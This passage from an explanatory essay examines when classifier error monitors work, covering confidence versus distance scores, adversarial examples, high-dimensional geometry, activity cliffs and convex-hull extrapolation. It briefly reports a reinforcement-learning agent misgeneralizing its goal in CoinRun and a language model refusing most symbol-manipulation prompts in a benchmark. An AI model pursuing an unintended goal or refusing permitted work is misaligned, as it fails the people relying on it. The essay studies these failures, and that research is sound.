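| Test images | Average selective risk, confidence | Average selective risk, Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, shifted | 6.3% | 9.5% |
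| CIFAR-100, familiar | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100, new varieties of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as new classes | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-100, with TinyImageNet as new classes | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100, with house numbers as new classes | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Distance did better than confidence only with new classes, and only with some of them. In those tests, Jaeger and colleagues left out the familiar images that the classifier got wrong. The remaining errors were exactly the novel images, so detecting novelty was the same task as detecting errors. Confidence did better, often by a lot, in tests where the classifier could still label a shifted image correctly.

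One likely reason is that many errors occur where familiar classes overlap. An image that could be a cat or a dog may lie among the training images and so count as safe by distance, but the classifier will probably classify it with low confidence. Li and colleagues consider this a weakness of using confidence to detect novelty, since an ambiguous image may be familiar. But it helps in catching errors, because the model is more likely to be wrong about ambiguous images.

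Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can distort the comparison. A very confident classifier gives many images a probability so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1, which removes the differences between them. On familiar CIFAR-10 images, the average selective risk for confidence was 0.35% with ordinary 32-bit numbers but 0.10% with 64-bit numbers. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.15%, so a builder using 32-bit numbers would have wrongly concluded that distance was better.

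### Errors that a perfect novelty detector misses

Distance scores may do badly at catching errors only because they are imperfect novelty detectors. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin and colleagues tested this by simulating a perfect detector. They knew which images came from the novel data set, so they could flag exactly those. They then counted how many of the classifier's errors this caught, using two networks and 27 combinations of familiar and novel data.

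Even when the novel images came from new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most experiments. It did worse when the novel images were altered versions of familiar ones. The errors it missed were on familiar images, so better novelty detection could not catch them.

They also brightened the CIFAR-10 test images, which lowered one network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4% at twice the original brightness and to 37.9% at four times. These figures give a simple example of what a perfect novelty detector would do. Suppose a builder tests the network on 1,000 original images and 1,000 brightened ones, and the detector flags exactly the brightened ones:

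| Brightness of the altered images | Errors on original images | Errors on altered images | Share of all errors caught | Share of alarms with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the original | 63 | 196 | 76% | 20% |
| Four times the original | 63 | 621 | 91% | 62% |

With the milder change, four out of five alarms would reject a correct answer, and the monitor would still miss a quarter of the errors. People can also disagree about whether images at twice the brightness should count as novel, but whether the network labelled them correctly is a matter of fact. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend judging a monitor directly by the errors it catches.

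The monitor that looks best depends on whether the test measures error detection or novelty detection. In a comparison of six monitors, including the Mahalanobis distance and the box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues, the box monitor clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out at novelty detection.

If the aim is to detect errors, it also makes sense to fit the volume only to training examples that the model gets right, as Henzinger and colleagues did. One of the networks that Guérin and colleagues tested misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but such images were often outliers that made the boxes much larger. Leaving them out takes almost no extra work, and in a simplified box monitor it slightly raised the average share of errors caught, from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were justified stayed at about 68%.

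### High confidence far from the data

The strongest reason not to rely on confidence alone is that a common kind of network is almost always highly confident about inputs far enough from its training data, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. A network built from such units divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. A straight line outwards from the origin crosses a limited number of boundaries and then stays in one region, where each class score changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes tie for the fastest growth, one score's lead over the rest keeps growing, and the probability of that class approaches 1.

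The fruit sorter has the same weakness. Suppose it converts its score into a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the absolute difference between height and width. The training pear at (3, 4) has g = 1 and gets a confidence of 73%. The cucumber at (0, 7) has g = 7 and gets 99.9%, and a cucumber twice as tall would get more than 99.9999%. Rejecting the fruits with the lowest confidence would remove real pears long before a cucumber. The proof holds only "almost always" because there are exceptions, such as objects whose width equals their height, which get 50% however large they are.

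Jaeger and colleagues' results don't contradict this. The proof concerns inputs arbitrarily far from the training data, but pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum, so no image can be that far away. Most of their tests also used realistic changes that leave an image fairly close to the training data. Confidence can predict errors well on such images and still be worthless when a broken sensor sends enormous values. A builder therefore has more reason to add a distance check for measurements with no natural limits than for ordinary photographs.

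Training can reduce a network's overconfidence far from its data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes two remedies from Hein and colleagues' work. One adds artificial inputs during training and penalises the network for being confident about them. The other searches around each artificial input for the point where the network is most confident, and lowers its confidence there. Hein and colleagues report that their technique greatly reduced confidence far from the data without reducing the network's accuracy on its original task.

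### Recent comparisons

Later work has mostly compared how well distance and confidence detect novelty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) tested both on four novel data sets. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the average AUROC was 0.907 for confidence, 0.897 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.931 for the distance to the nearest neighbours. For CIFAR-100, the averages were 0.793, 0.685 and 0.829. Nearest neighbours did best in both cases, while the Mahalanobis distance did worse than confidence, even though it was designed to detect novelty.

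Stoica and colleagues' own score measures how far an input's activations would have to move for the network to choose each of the other classes, averages these distances, and divides the average by the distance from the centre of the training data. A high score means a familiar input. Of its two versions, one did better on CIFAR-10, reaching 0.935, and the other did better on CIFAR-100, reaching 0.971.

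These large gains on CIFAR-100 are in detecting novelty rather than in predicting error. For the fruits, with the nearest training fruit of the other class as the point to reach, the score is 1.17 for the cucumber, 1.61 for the ordinary pear and 2.24 for the squat pear. The score correctly ranks the cucumber as the most novel, but it ranks the squat pear, which the sorter gets wrong, as the most familiar.

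On catching errors, the recent studies cited in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* point the same way as Jaeger and colleagues' results.

### When distance adds to confidence

Even if confidence predicts errors better overall, distance may still catch some errors that confidence misses. To check, the builder can divide the labelled cases by both signals at once. Suppose the 1,000 cases in the worked example divide like this, where "far" means the farthest group and "unconfident" means the 250 least confident cases:

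| | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 errors in 650 cases (0.5%) | 12 errors in 100 cases (12%) |
| Unconfident | 32 errors in 100 cases (32%) | 53 errors in 150 cases (35%) |

Among the unconfident cases, distance makes almost no difference to the error rate. Among the confident ones, the error rate is about 26 times as high for far cases as for near ones, so a distance check adds a lot. If only two of the 100 confident but far cases had been errors, their error rate would have been the same as for all confident cases, and the check would have added nothing.

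The builder might now reject any case that is either far or unconfident. This leaves 3 errors in 650 cases, or 0.5%, but coverage has also fallen to 65%, and rejecting more cases usually lowers the risk whichever signal is used. The combined rule should therefore be compared with confidence alone at the same coverage. If rejecting the next 100 least confident cases removes 6 of the 15 remaining errors, 9 are left in 650 cases, or 1.4%. Using distance as well as confidence then lowers the risk by 0.9 percentage points.

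A combined score can replace the two separate thresholds. Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image*, multiply two estimated probabilities:

P(right) ≥ P(right, if the input is in-distribution) × P(in-distribution).

The score multiplies the probability that the classifier would be right about the input if it were familiar by the probability that the input is familiar. The estimate of the first comes from the classifier's calibrated class probabilities, and the estimate of the second comes from the Mahalanobis distances to the classes. If these estimates are 95% and 20%, the score is 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19.

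The score is a lower limit because it counts every answer to a novel input as wrong. In this example, the true probability of a right answer could be anywhere from 0.19, if the model is always wrong about novel inputs, to 0.99, if it is always right about them. The lower limit is appropriate for an input from a new class, but it may be far too low for one that merely looks different. The builder can measure how much too low only with labelled examples of that kind of input.

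Any combination has thresholds or weights that the builder can overfit to the labelled data, so the builder should choose them on one part of the data and draw the final risk–coverage curve on another. The second part should include a kind of shift that is absent from the first, such as a different orchard, because a rule tuned on one kind of novelty may not work on another.

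## Errors close to the training data

A check that combines distance with confidence still misses some errors, including some so close to a training example that any reasonable bounding volume would include them. These errors occur when one of the five conditions for trusting a model near its training data fails.

### A model that changes too fast

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that an image classifier does not always meet the condition that its output changes slowly. They noted that arguments for deep networks took for granted that a network would be right very close to a training example, which is half of the closeness assumption.

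To test this, they took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it output a chosen wrong label. They found such a change for every image they tried, on all the networks they studied, and called the altered images adversarial examples. In one set of photographs, they made changes that were hard to see but led AlexNet, a well-known network, to label every photograph "ostrich". The typical change per pixel was 0.0065, on a scale from 0 to 1.

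One of their networks for handwritten digits misclassified only 1.64% of test images. A typical change of 0.058 per pixel was enough to make it misclassify every training image, yet random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors. The errors are therefore close to the training images but lie in directions that random noise almost never takes.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute adversarial examples to the linear nature of neural networks. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, and every weight is 0.1 or −0.1. Moving each pixel by 0.05 in the direction that raises the score adds 784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 3.92 to it. If each pixel moves by 0.05 in a random direction instead, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by only 0.1 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.14.

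Such carefully chosen changes undermine the closeness assumption for a system that somebody wants to fool. For a fruit sorter, it is reasonable to assume that ordinary inputs won't contain them. An attacker may not need access to the network. When Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for one digit network and gave them to another, the second network got 20.3% of them wrong.

Another reply is to include adversarial examples in the training data. Szegedy and colleagues did this and reduced a network's test error from about 1.6% to below 1.2%. Later versions of this method made networks more robust, but researchers still found errors just beyond the distance covered in training.

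### Errors on a sphere

In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) suspected that such errors don't require any particular flaw in the network. They invented a task with simple geometry, in which each input is a list of 500 numbers giving a random point on one of two spheres with the same centre. The model has to decide whether the sphere's radius is 1 or 1.3.

They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors by moving each point in small steps along its own sphere, so that its correct label never changed. On the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was on average 0.18 away from a random starting point. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

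No novelty detector can exclude these errors without also flagging familiar inputs. The errors lie on the sphere, where the data are equally dense everywhere, so even a detector based on the exact data distribution would accept them. A nearest-neighbour detector with a threshold of 0.18 would flag nearly every new point from the same distribution.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit on how far away the errors can be. Suppose a model misclassifies 1% of the inner sphere. By an older theorem about spheres, the average distance to the nearest error is greatest when all the errors form a single cap, the piece that a flat cut removes from a sphere. The size of the cap gives the limit:

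1. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/500. Its standard deviation is 1/√500 ≈ 0.045, and its distribution is close to a bell curve.
2. A bell curve has 1% of its mass more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. The cap therefore contains the points whose first coordinate is above 2.33/√500 ≈ 0.10.
3. A typical point has a first coordinate near 0, so it has to move only about 0.10 to reach the cap.

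For comparison, two random points x and y are usually about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, because their squared distance is 2 − 2(x·y) and the inner product x·y is usually close to 0. A typical point is therefore nearly 14 times closer to an error than to another typical point. This happens only in many dimensions. On an ordinary circle, errors covering 1% of the circumference can all lie in one short arc, and the average point is then 1.25 from the nearest error.

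Making the model more accurate moves the errors away only slowly:

| Share of the inner sphere misclassified | Greatest possible average distance to an error, 500 dimensions |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 0.14 |
| One in a million | 0.21 |
| One in a billion | 0.27 |

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs. Whenever a network's error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to its nearest error was close to this limit.

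The theorem assumes only that the model makes some errors, so its limit doesn't apply to a model that makes none. One of the paper's simpler networks made no errors when it had unlimited training data. When trained on a million points, the same network again made no errors on 20 million test points, but its boundary was wrong along more than half of the 500 axes. More data can therefore solve the problem, but a test set can't confirm that it has, because a tiny error rate looks the same as zero.

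A better metric also solves the problem. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes that two points on the outer sphere are usually farther apart than an outer point and an inner one. With radii of 1 and 1.3, an outer point is typically 1.64 from an inner point and 1.84 from another outer point, so a nearest-neighbour classifier fails. But a single well-chosen feature gives a near-perfect classifier. The length of the input would work, since it is always 1 or 1.3, but the builder has to know that length determines the answer.

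The theorem's assumptions about the data are much stronger. It requires inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, which photographs are not. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) derives similar limits for other kinds of data if a class takes up enough of the space. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contains 1% of the images but whose average distance from the images is 6.59. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Geometry alone doesn't force errors to be that close, so better training could move them farther away.

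### Small changes and current language models

Small changes also cause errors in language models, although some kinds of change now have little effect on the best models. In *MathRobust-LV* (2025), rewording mathematics problems lowered GPT-5's accuracy only from 97.7% to 96.9%. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changed the format of problems from a mathematics competition in 13 ways. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by more for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, but that model refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, and a refusal is less dangerous than a wrong answer.

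Other tests are less encouraging. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that changing individual words lowered the performance of Claude Opus 4.5 about as much as that of open-weight models. *AgentPerturb* (2026) tested ten frontier models on multi-step tasks and found that models with identical scores on the unaltered tasks dropped by very different amounts when the tasks were altered. A good score on familiar inputs is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy on slightly altered ones.

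Some of the recorded errors may be due to ambiguous questions. An earlier study, GSM-Symbolic, found that accuracy fell sharply when researchers added irrelevant details to mathematics problems. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a repeat of the test in March 2026 with three models, including Claude Opus 4.6. The drop was far smaller after the removal of ambiguous questions, in which a model could reasonably have treated the added details as relevant.

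All of these tests changed the inputs in fixed ways. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the most damaging change to each input, and an attacker who did the same to a language model might find many more errors.

### Molecules on a cliff

In drug discovery, errors close to the training data often occur because the true answer changes too fast between similar molecules. Chemists have long relied on the principle that similar molecules have similar properties, and *When Molecular Similarity Works* (2026) explains that modern predictive models are also based on it. The exceptions are activity cliffs, which *Investigating Graph Neural Networks and Classical Feature-Extraction Techniques* (2024) defines as pairs of small molecules with very similar structures but unexpectedly different strengths of binding to the same biological target. One of its examples is a pair that binds to factor Xa, a protein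 involved in blood clotting.

Suppose two molecules are 0.1 apart on a distance scale from 0 to 1, and one binds 100 times as strongly as the other. Their activities differ by 2 on the logarithmic scale that chemists use, so the true activity function has a Lipschitz constant of at least 2/0.1 = 20. A model that predicts the same activity for both must be wrong by a factor of at least ten for at least one of them. If one is in the training data, an applicability domain based on distance will almost certainly include the other.

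The MoleculeACE benchmark marks the molecules that belong to activity cliffs and compares a model's typical error on them with its error on the rest (*Deep Learning Foundation Models from Classical Molecular Descriptors*, 2025). *Tabular foundation models for in-context prediction of molecular properties* (2026) tested new models that did very well overall, but their errors were still usually larger on cliff molecules, by an amount that varied between data sets. More flexible models don't avoid the problem, since earlier studies found the same drop in accuracy with deep networks.

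The defender can reply that the distance measure was poor, and that a better description of the molecules would put the two sides of a cliff far apart. *Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry* (2026) partly supports this. It used features of a molecule's three-dimensional shape to rank the positions where a small change is likely to have a large effect. On a measure where 1 is perfect, its ranking scored 0.910 across 50 biological targets and 0.878 on chemistry from a later period. A builder could use such a ranking to raise an alarm near a likely cliff, even when the new molecule is close to the training data.

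But the method could not determine which change to make at those positions, and finding out still requires experiments. Testing more molecules near a cliff improves the model there, but does not guarantee that it will correctly predict the effect of the next untested modification.

### Edited mathematics problems

Changing a few words in a mathematics problem can also change the answer completely. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 of the hardest problems from the standard MATH benchmark and had mathematically trained annotators write two variants of each, making as few edits as possible while changing the answer. The original method still worked for one variant, but the other needed a different, harder method.

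For example, in one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them are chosen at random. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 10/120 = 1/12. The harder variant is to find the probability that, when three presenters are chosen in order, the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, and the two neighbours can go in either order, so the answer is 20/720 = 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in half of 20 attempts. In 30% of its failures, it used the original condition and answered 1/12.

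Models from that period did much worse when the method changed:

| Model | Original problems | Edited, same method | Edited, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

A distance check would have had little chance of catching these failures. Huang and colleagues used a separate encoder to rank the originals by their similarity to each variant, and the matching original nearly always came first. The rankings scored 0.986 for the variants that needed a new method and 0.995 for the others, where 1 means that the matching original always came first.

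*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) objects that the new variants are harder, which confounds difficulty with the type of change. A fair test of the closeness assumption would compare the variants with equally hard problems that resemble nothing in the training data.

Some evidence suggests that closeness to the training data itself caused errors. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors by hand and estimate that o1-mini made 40% of its errors, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 25%, by applying what the model had memorised about the original problem. They also found that showing a model the original problem with its solution could make it worse at the harder variant.

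Newer models score so high on MATH problems that Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard for a set of them, no longer adds new models. Gemini 3 Pro leads it at 96.4%. Edits can still lower scores on other tests. *RIDE* (2025) rewrote competition problems to make them harder, and the scores of 23 models fell by an average of 21.7% of their original value. GPT-5's score fell too, although o3-mini's was unchanged on one of the two problem sets. The objection about difficulty also applies here.

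It applies less to a test of whether models understand short computer programs. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) took 684 programs from a benchmark and changed only their inputs. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 19.5 percentage points, from 99.1%, while Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better on the new inputs than on the originals. Large drops near familiar problems are therefore avoidable, but a high score on the familiar problems doesn't show which models avoid them.

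### Shortcuts

A distance can also fail to reflect a change that matters to the answer. This is particularly likely when a model has learned a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data for the wrong reason. Geirhos and colleagues drew attention to such cases in 2020, calling them shortcut learning.

Langosco and colleagues give an example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained an agent, a model that chooses actions, to play a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often went past it to the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had required the same actions in every training level, so nothing in training favoured the intended goal.

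The agent still collects many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels where the coin had been moved, but a baseline agent used to estimate accidental collection got it in 55.5%.

If a picture has 4,096 pixels and a coin covers 20 of them, moving the coin changes at most 40 pixels, or about 1%. Two ordinary training levels differ by far more than that, so a volume fitted to the pixels would accept the level with the moved coin.

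More varied data can fix the agent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with training coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere. But the builder had to know to vary the coin's position. Designing a better metric requires the same knowledge. If the detector recorded the coin's position as a separate measurement, a coin in the middle would be far outside the training range.

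Medical images contain many possible shortcuts, and no one has a full list of them. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) mentions marks specific to one hospital and variables that reflect how patients are treated. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that subtle differences in how a machine takes an image can make a model less accurate without triggering a distance-based alarm. It adds that networks are deliberately trained to be insensitive to variation that seems irrelevant, so their activations may not reveal the difference either.

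Gilmer and colleagues calculated that a model classifying points on the two spheres in 2,000 dimensions could ignore 62% of the coordinates and still have an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁴, too low for anyone to notice. The few points it misclassified would be those whose length came mostly from the ignored coordinates.

The assumption that models are accurate near their training data is useful for prediction only if people choose the distance metric before seeing the errors. If they choose it afterwards, they can explain away any error close to the training data by picking another metric that puts the input far away, so the assumption can never be wrong. A builder therefore has to settle on a metric and then check it on labelled cases.

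### Rare subgroups and wrong labels

Some models are wrong near their training data because they never learned the right answer there. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) studies this problem in medical images, where one label often covers several conditions that look different. "Lung cancer", for instance, includes solid and subsolid tumours, in the centre of the lung or near its edge. The paper reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets that the labels didn't distinguish.

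An average can hide such a gap, as with the squat pears. If a model is right about 98% of common tumours and 78% of a rare kind that makes up 5% of cases, its overall accuracy is still 97%. The rare tumours are in the training data, so a volume that encloses that data will usually include them.

The usual response is to find the subgroup and give it more weight. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for one. Experts can label the likely subgroups in advance, somebody can inspect the model's errors for patterns, or an algorithm can group similar cases and compare the groups' error rates. All three have drawbacks. With 1,000 test cases, only 50 would be rare ones, so an accuracy of 78% on them would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

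Once the groups are known, a training method called GroupDRO can focus on the group where the model does worst. *Beyond Metadata* points out that such methods often assume the groups can be identified, but that medical records often lack the information needed to do this. Automatic grouping helps if the members of the subgroup lie close together in the chosen space, but they may not.

The builder can also fit the volume only to examples the model gets right, as some box monitors do. The model should not have trained on these examples, because a large network can memorise the labels of rare cases without learning to recognise new ones. Even then, the volume excludes a rare subgroup only if that subgroup occupies its own part of the space.

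Wrong labels produce errors even closer to the data. If somebody labels the training pear at (3, 4) "apple", a model that copies the nearest training label will call a real pear at exactly that point an apple. Random mistakes are fairly harmless when there is plenty of data. Suppose 2% of labels are wrong, independently of each other, and five training fruits lie very close to a new fruit of the same kind. Copying one label gives an error rate of 2%, but a majority vote of the five gives about 0.008%.

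More data from the same source doesn't help if the mistakes are systematic. If the person labelling the fruit always labels squat pears as apples, the training examples closest to a squat pear will all have the label "apple". The test labels contain the same mistake, so the model's measured error for squat pears could be 0. Only a more reliable source of labels would reveal the problem.

### A new rule for old inputs

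A model that learned the right answers can become wrong when the rule changes. Suppose a clinic diagnoses high blood pressure at readings of 140 or above, and a model trained on its diagnoses is correct for 98% of patients. The clinic then lowers the limit to 130. If 15% of patients have readings from 130 to 139 and the model labels them all healthy, its error rate rises from 2% to as much as 17%.

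No novelty detector that uses only the patient's measurements can detect this change, because a patient with a reading of 135 gets the same score before and after it. The false-alarm rate also stays the same as long as the mix of patients does. Tightening the volume or adding more of the old data would not help.

Adding the date to the measurements wouldn't identify the patients whose diagnosis is now wrong. Every patient after the training period would lie outside the range of training dates, so the detector would flag them all, whether or not the rule had changed. The flags might still be a useful reminder to test the model again.

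If the clinic announces the new limit, the builder can relabel the stored readings and retrain the model without data from new patients. Otherwise, somebody has to keep checking a sample of the model's recent answers. Among 100 newly labelled patients, the builder would expect about 17 errors instead of 2, which is more than enough to notice.

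## Correct answers far from the training data

A detector can also err by flagging an input that the model would have answered correctly, as happened with the large pear at (6, 7). The Lipschitz argument allows many such cases. How common they are depends partly on how "far" is defined. Under one standard definition, almost every input to an image classifier is far from the training data, but the classifier is still usually right.

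### Outside the hull

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, call a prediction interpolation if the input lies in the convex hull of the training data and extrapolation if it is outside. They argue that interpolation almost never happens with more than about 100 dimensions. They conclude that being outside the hull is a poor indicator of whether a model will be right, since image classifiers work well on inputs with far more than 100 dimensions.

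They support this with a theorem they credit to Bárány and Füredi (1988), *On the shape of the convex hull of random points*. As they state it, the theorem concerns N training points and one new point, all drawn uniformly at random from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the new point is almost certain to be inside the hull if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and almost certain to be outside if N is below it. For d = 100, this threshold is 2⁵⁰/100 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹³ points, about ten million times the size of ImageNet.

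Photographs don't fill a ball evenly, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Even for a ball, 10¹³ points are nowhere near enough, as a short calculation shows:

1. In a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1, a random point lies within a distance r of the centre with probability r¹⁰⁰. Half of all points are therefore more than 0.993 from the centre.
2. Take a new point at that distance and cut the ball with a flat slice through it, at right angles to the line from the centre. The piece beyond the cut has only about 10⁻⁹⁵ of the ball's volume.
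3. The new point can be inside the hull only if at least one training point lies in that piece or on the cut. With 10¹³ training points, the chance of this is about 10⁻⁸².

The formula 2^(d/2)/d applies to a different question: whether any of the N points lies inside the hull of the others. That happens with far fewer points, because a very large sample includes a few points unusually close to the centre.

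Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou (2020), in *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes*, give the number of training points needed for a new point to probably fall inside their convex hull. In d dimensions, this is about d^(d/2) for points drawn from a ball and about 2.139^d for points drawn from a cube. For d = 100, that is 10¹⁰⁰ and 10³³ points. These figures are rough because the formulas are exact only in the limit of many dimensions, but the correction strengthens the case of Balestriero and colleagues.

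Other researchers had noticed the problem earlier. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a new point almost never falls in the hull when there are more dimensions than training points, which makes the hull useless as a test. For example, three points in ordinary space form a flat triangle, and a random fourth point almost never lies in it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) adds that new points almost never fall in the hull even when they come from the same source as the training data, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape is near its boundary.

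### Tests on images

Balestriero and colleagues tested whether real images behave the same way. They reduced handwritten digits, CIFAR photographs and ImageNet photographs to between 1 and 147 numbers each, either by keeping only the centre of the image or by smoothing and shrinking the whole image. The share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially as they kept more numbers, and became negligible long before they reached the full image.

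One might hope that a trained network arranges images so that new ones fall between old ones. To test this, they passed the images through ResNet18, a standard network pretrained on ImageNet, and kept 10, 20 or 30 of its 512 activations at random. The average share of test images inside the hull was:

| Images | 10 activations | 20 activations | 30 activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95% | 52% | 14% |
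| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

With 30 activations from an untrained copy of the network, the shares inside the hull were 0%, 0% and 3%. Training therefore moved some of the digits inside the hull but made almost no difference to the photographs. With 30 random mixtures of the pixels, 15% of the CIFAR photographs and 22% of the ImageNet photographs were inside, more than with either network, but none of the digits were.

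All these test images came from the same source as the training images, so a detector that used the hull of all 512 activations would raise a false alarm for nearly every familiar image. But the experiments only count images inside and outside the hull. They don't compare a classifier's accuracy on the two groups or test whether accuracy falls as images get farther outside the hull.

### Whether the hull measures nearness

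A point outside the hull can still be very close to the training data. Suppose 1,000 training points are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. The hull is a polygon whose corners are the training points, so every other point on the circle is outside it. Yet every point on the circle is within about 0.003 of a training point and within 0.000005 of the hull. A nearest-neighbour detector with a threshold of 0.004 would accept them all.

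The same reply applies to any detector whose threshold is set on a calibration set, because such a detector accepts most new inputs from the same source, whether or not they fall inside the hull. The results therefore rule out the hull as a bounding volume for high-dimensional data, but they are not evidence against distance scores.

Another reply is that real data occupy few effective dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues tested this on simulated data. Adding more measurements did not change how many training points the hull needed when the data lay in a flat four-dimensional subspace, but the number still grew exponentially when the data lay along a single curve that bent through many dimensions. The number depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. Nearest-neighbour coverage depends instead on the curve itself, as the circle shows, so data with few effective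 dimensions can be easy to cover with small balls and almost impossible to cover with a hull.

The hull test also doesn't distinguish between points just outside the hull and points far outside it. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) measured how far CIFAR-10 test images lie from the hull and found that the distance was about 27% of the hull's diameter. It describes the images as "not too far outside" and suggests that a classifier can still classify them correctly because the class boundaries it learns inside the hull continue beyond it. Pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum, so the space of possible images is bounded, which limits how far wrong the boundaries can go outside the hull.

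A step of 27% is not tiny, however. *Over-parameterization* (2022), a direct response to Balestriero and colleagues, calls the amount of extrapolation in image classification "significant yet limited" and finds that classifiers need to extrapolate even in a feature space of 64 dimensions. So image classifiers get many answers right some way beyond their training data, but these measurements don't cover much larger steps.

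### How a model can be right at a distance

A model can be right far from its data if its formula has the correct form. Suppose somebody hangs loads of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 kg from a spring and measures stretches of 2.1, 3.9, 6.0, 8.1 and 9.9 cm. The spring really stretches by 2 cm per kilogram, and the rest is measurement error. The best-fitting straight line is 0.06 + 1.98 × load. A nearest-neighbour predictor trained on the same five measurements outputs the stretch recorded for the closest load:

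| Load | True stretch | Fitted line | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 kg | 6.4 cm | 6.4 cm | 6.0 cm |
| 6 kg | 12 cm | 11.9 cm | 9.9 cm |
| 10 kg | 20 cm | 19.9 cm | 9.9 cm |

At 10 kg, the line is wrong by 0.14 cm and the nearest-neighbour predictor by 10.1 cm. A detector that scores only the load gives both models the same novelty score, so no threshold on that score can accept the line's prediction and reject the nearest-neighbour predictor's.

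The earlier limit on a model's error explains the difference, because it grows with distance in proportion to how fast the error changes. Beyond the data, the line's error changes by only 0.02 cm per kilogram, while the nearest-neighbour predictor's error changes by 2 cm per kilogram because its output stays at 9.9 cm. At 5 kg, the error is 0.04 cm for the line and 0.1 cm for the nearest-neighbour predictor. At 10 kg, the limits are therefore 0.04 + 0.02 × 5 = 0.14 cm and 0.1 + 2 × 5 = 10.1 cm, exactly the errors in the example.

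The five measurements can't show that the straight line continues to 10 kg. If any load above 8 kg permanently deforms the spring, the line fits just as well up to 5 kg, but its prediction at 10 kg is wrong. Trusting the line at 10 kg requires some other basis, such as physics or the manufacturer's load limit.

Built-in symmetries can also make a model correct on inputs far from its training data. If a molecule has one atom at (0, 0) and another at (1, 0), a half turn about the first atom moves the second to (−1, 0), twice the molecule's length away, but doesn't change the molecule's energy. A model that uses only the distance between the atoms gives the same answer before and after the turn, while a detector that uses raw coordinates may flag the turned molecule as novel. The repeating function in *Exactness at Inference* worked the same way. Building in a symmetry that doesn't hold causes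 errors. Some drugs act differently from their mirror images, so a model that can't distinguish the two will be wrong about at least one of them.

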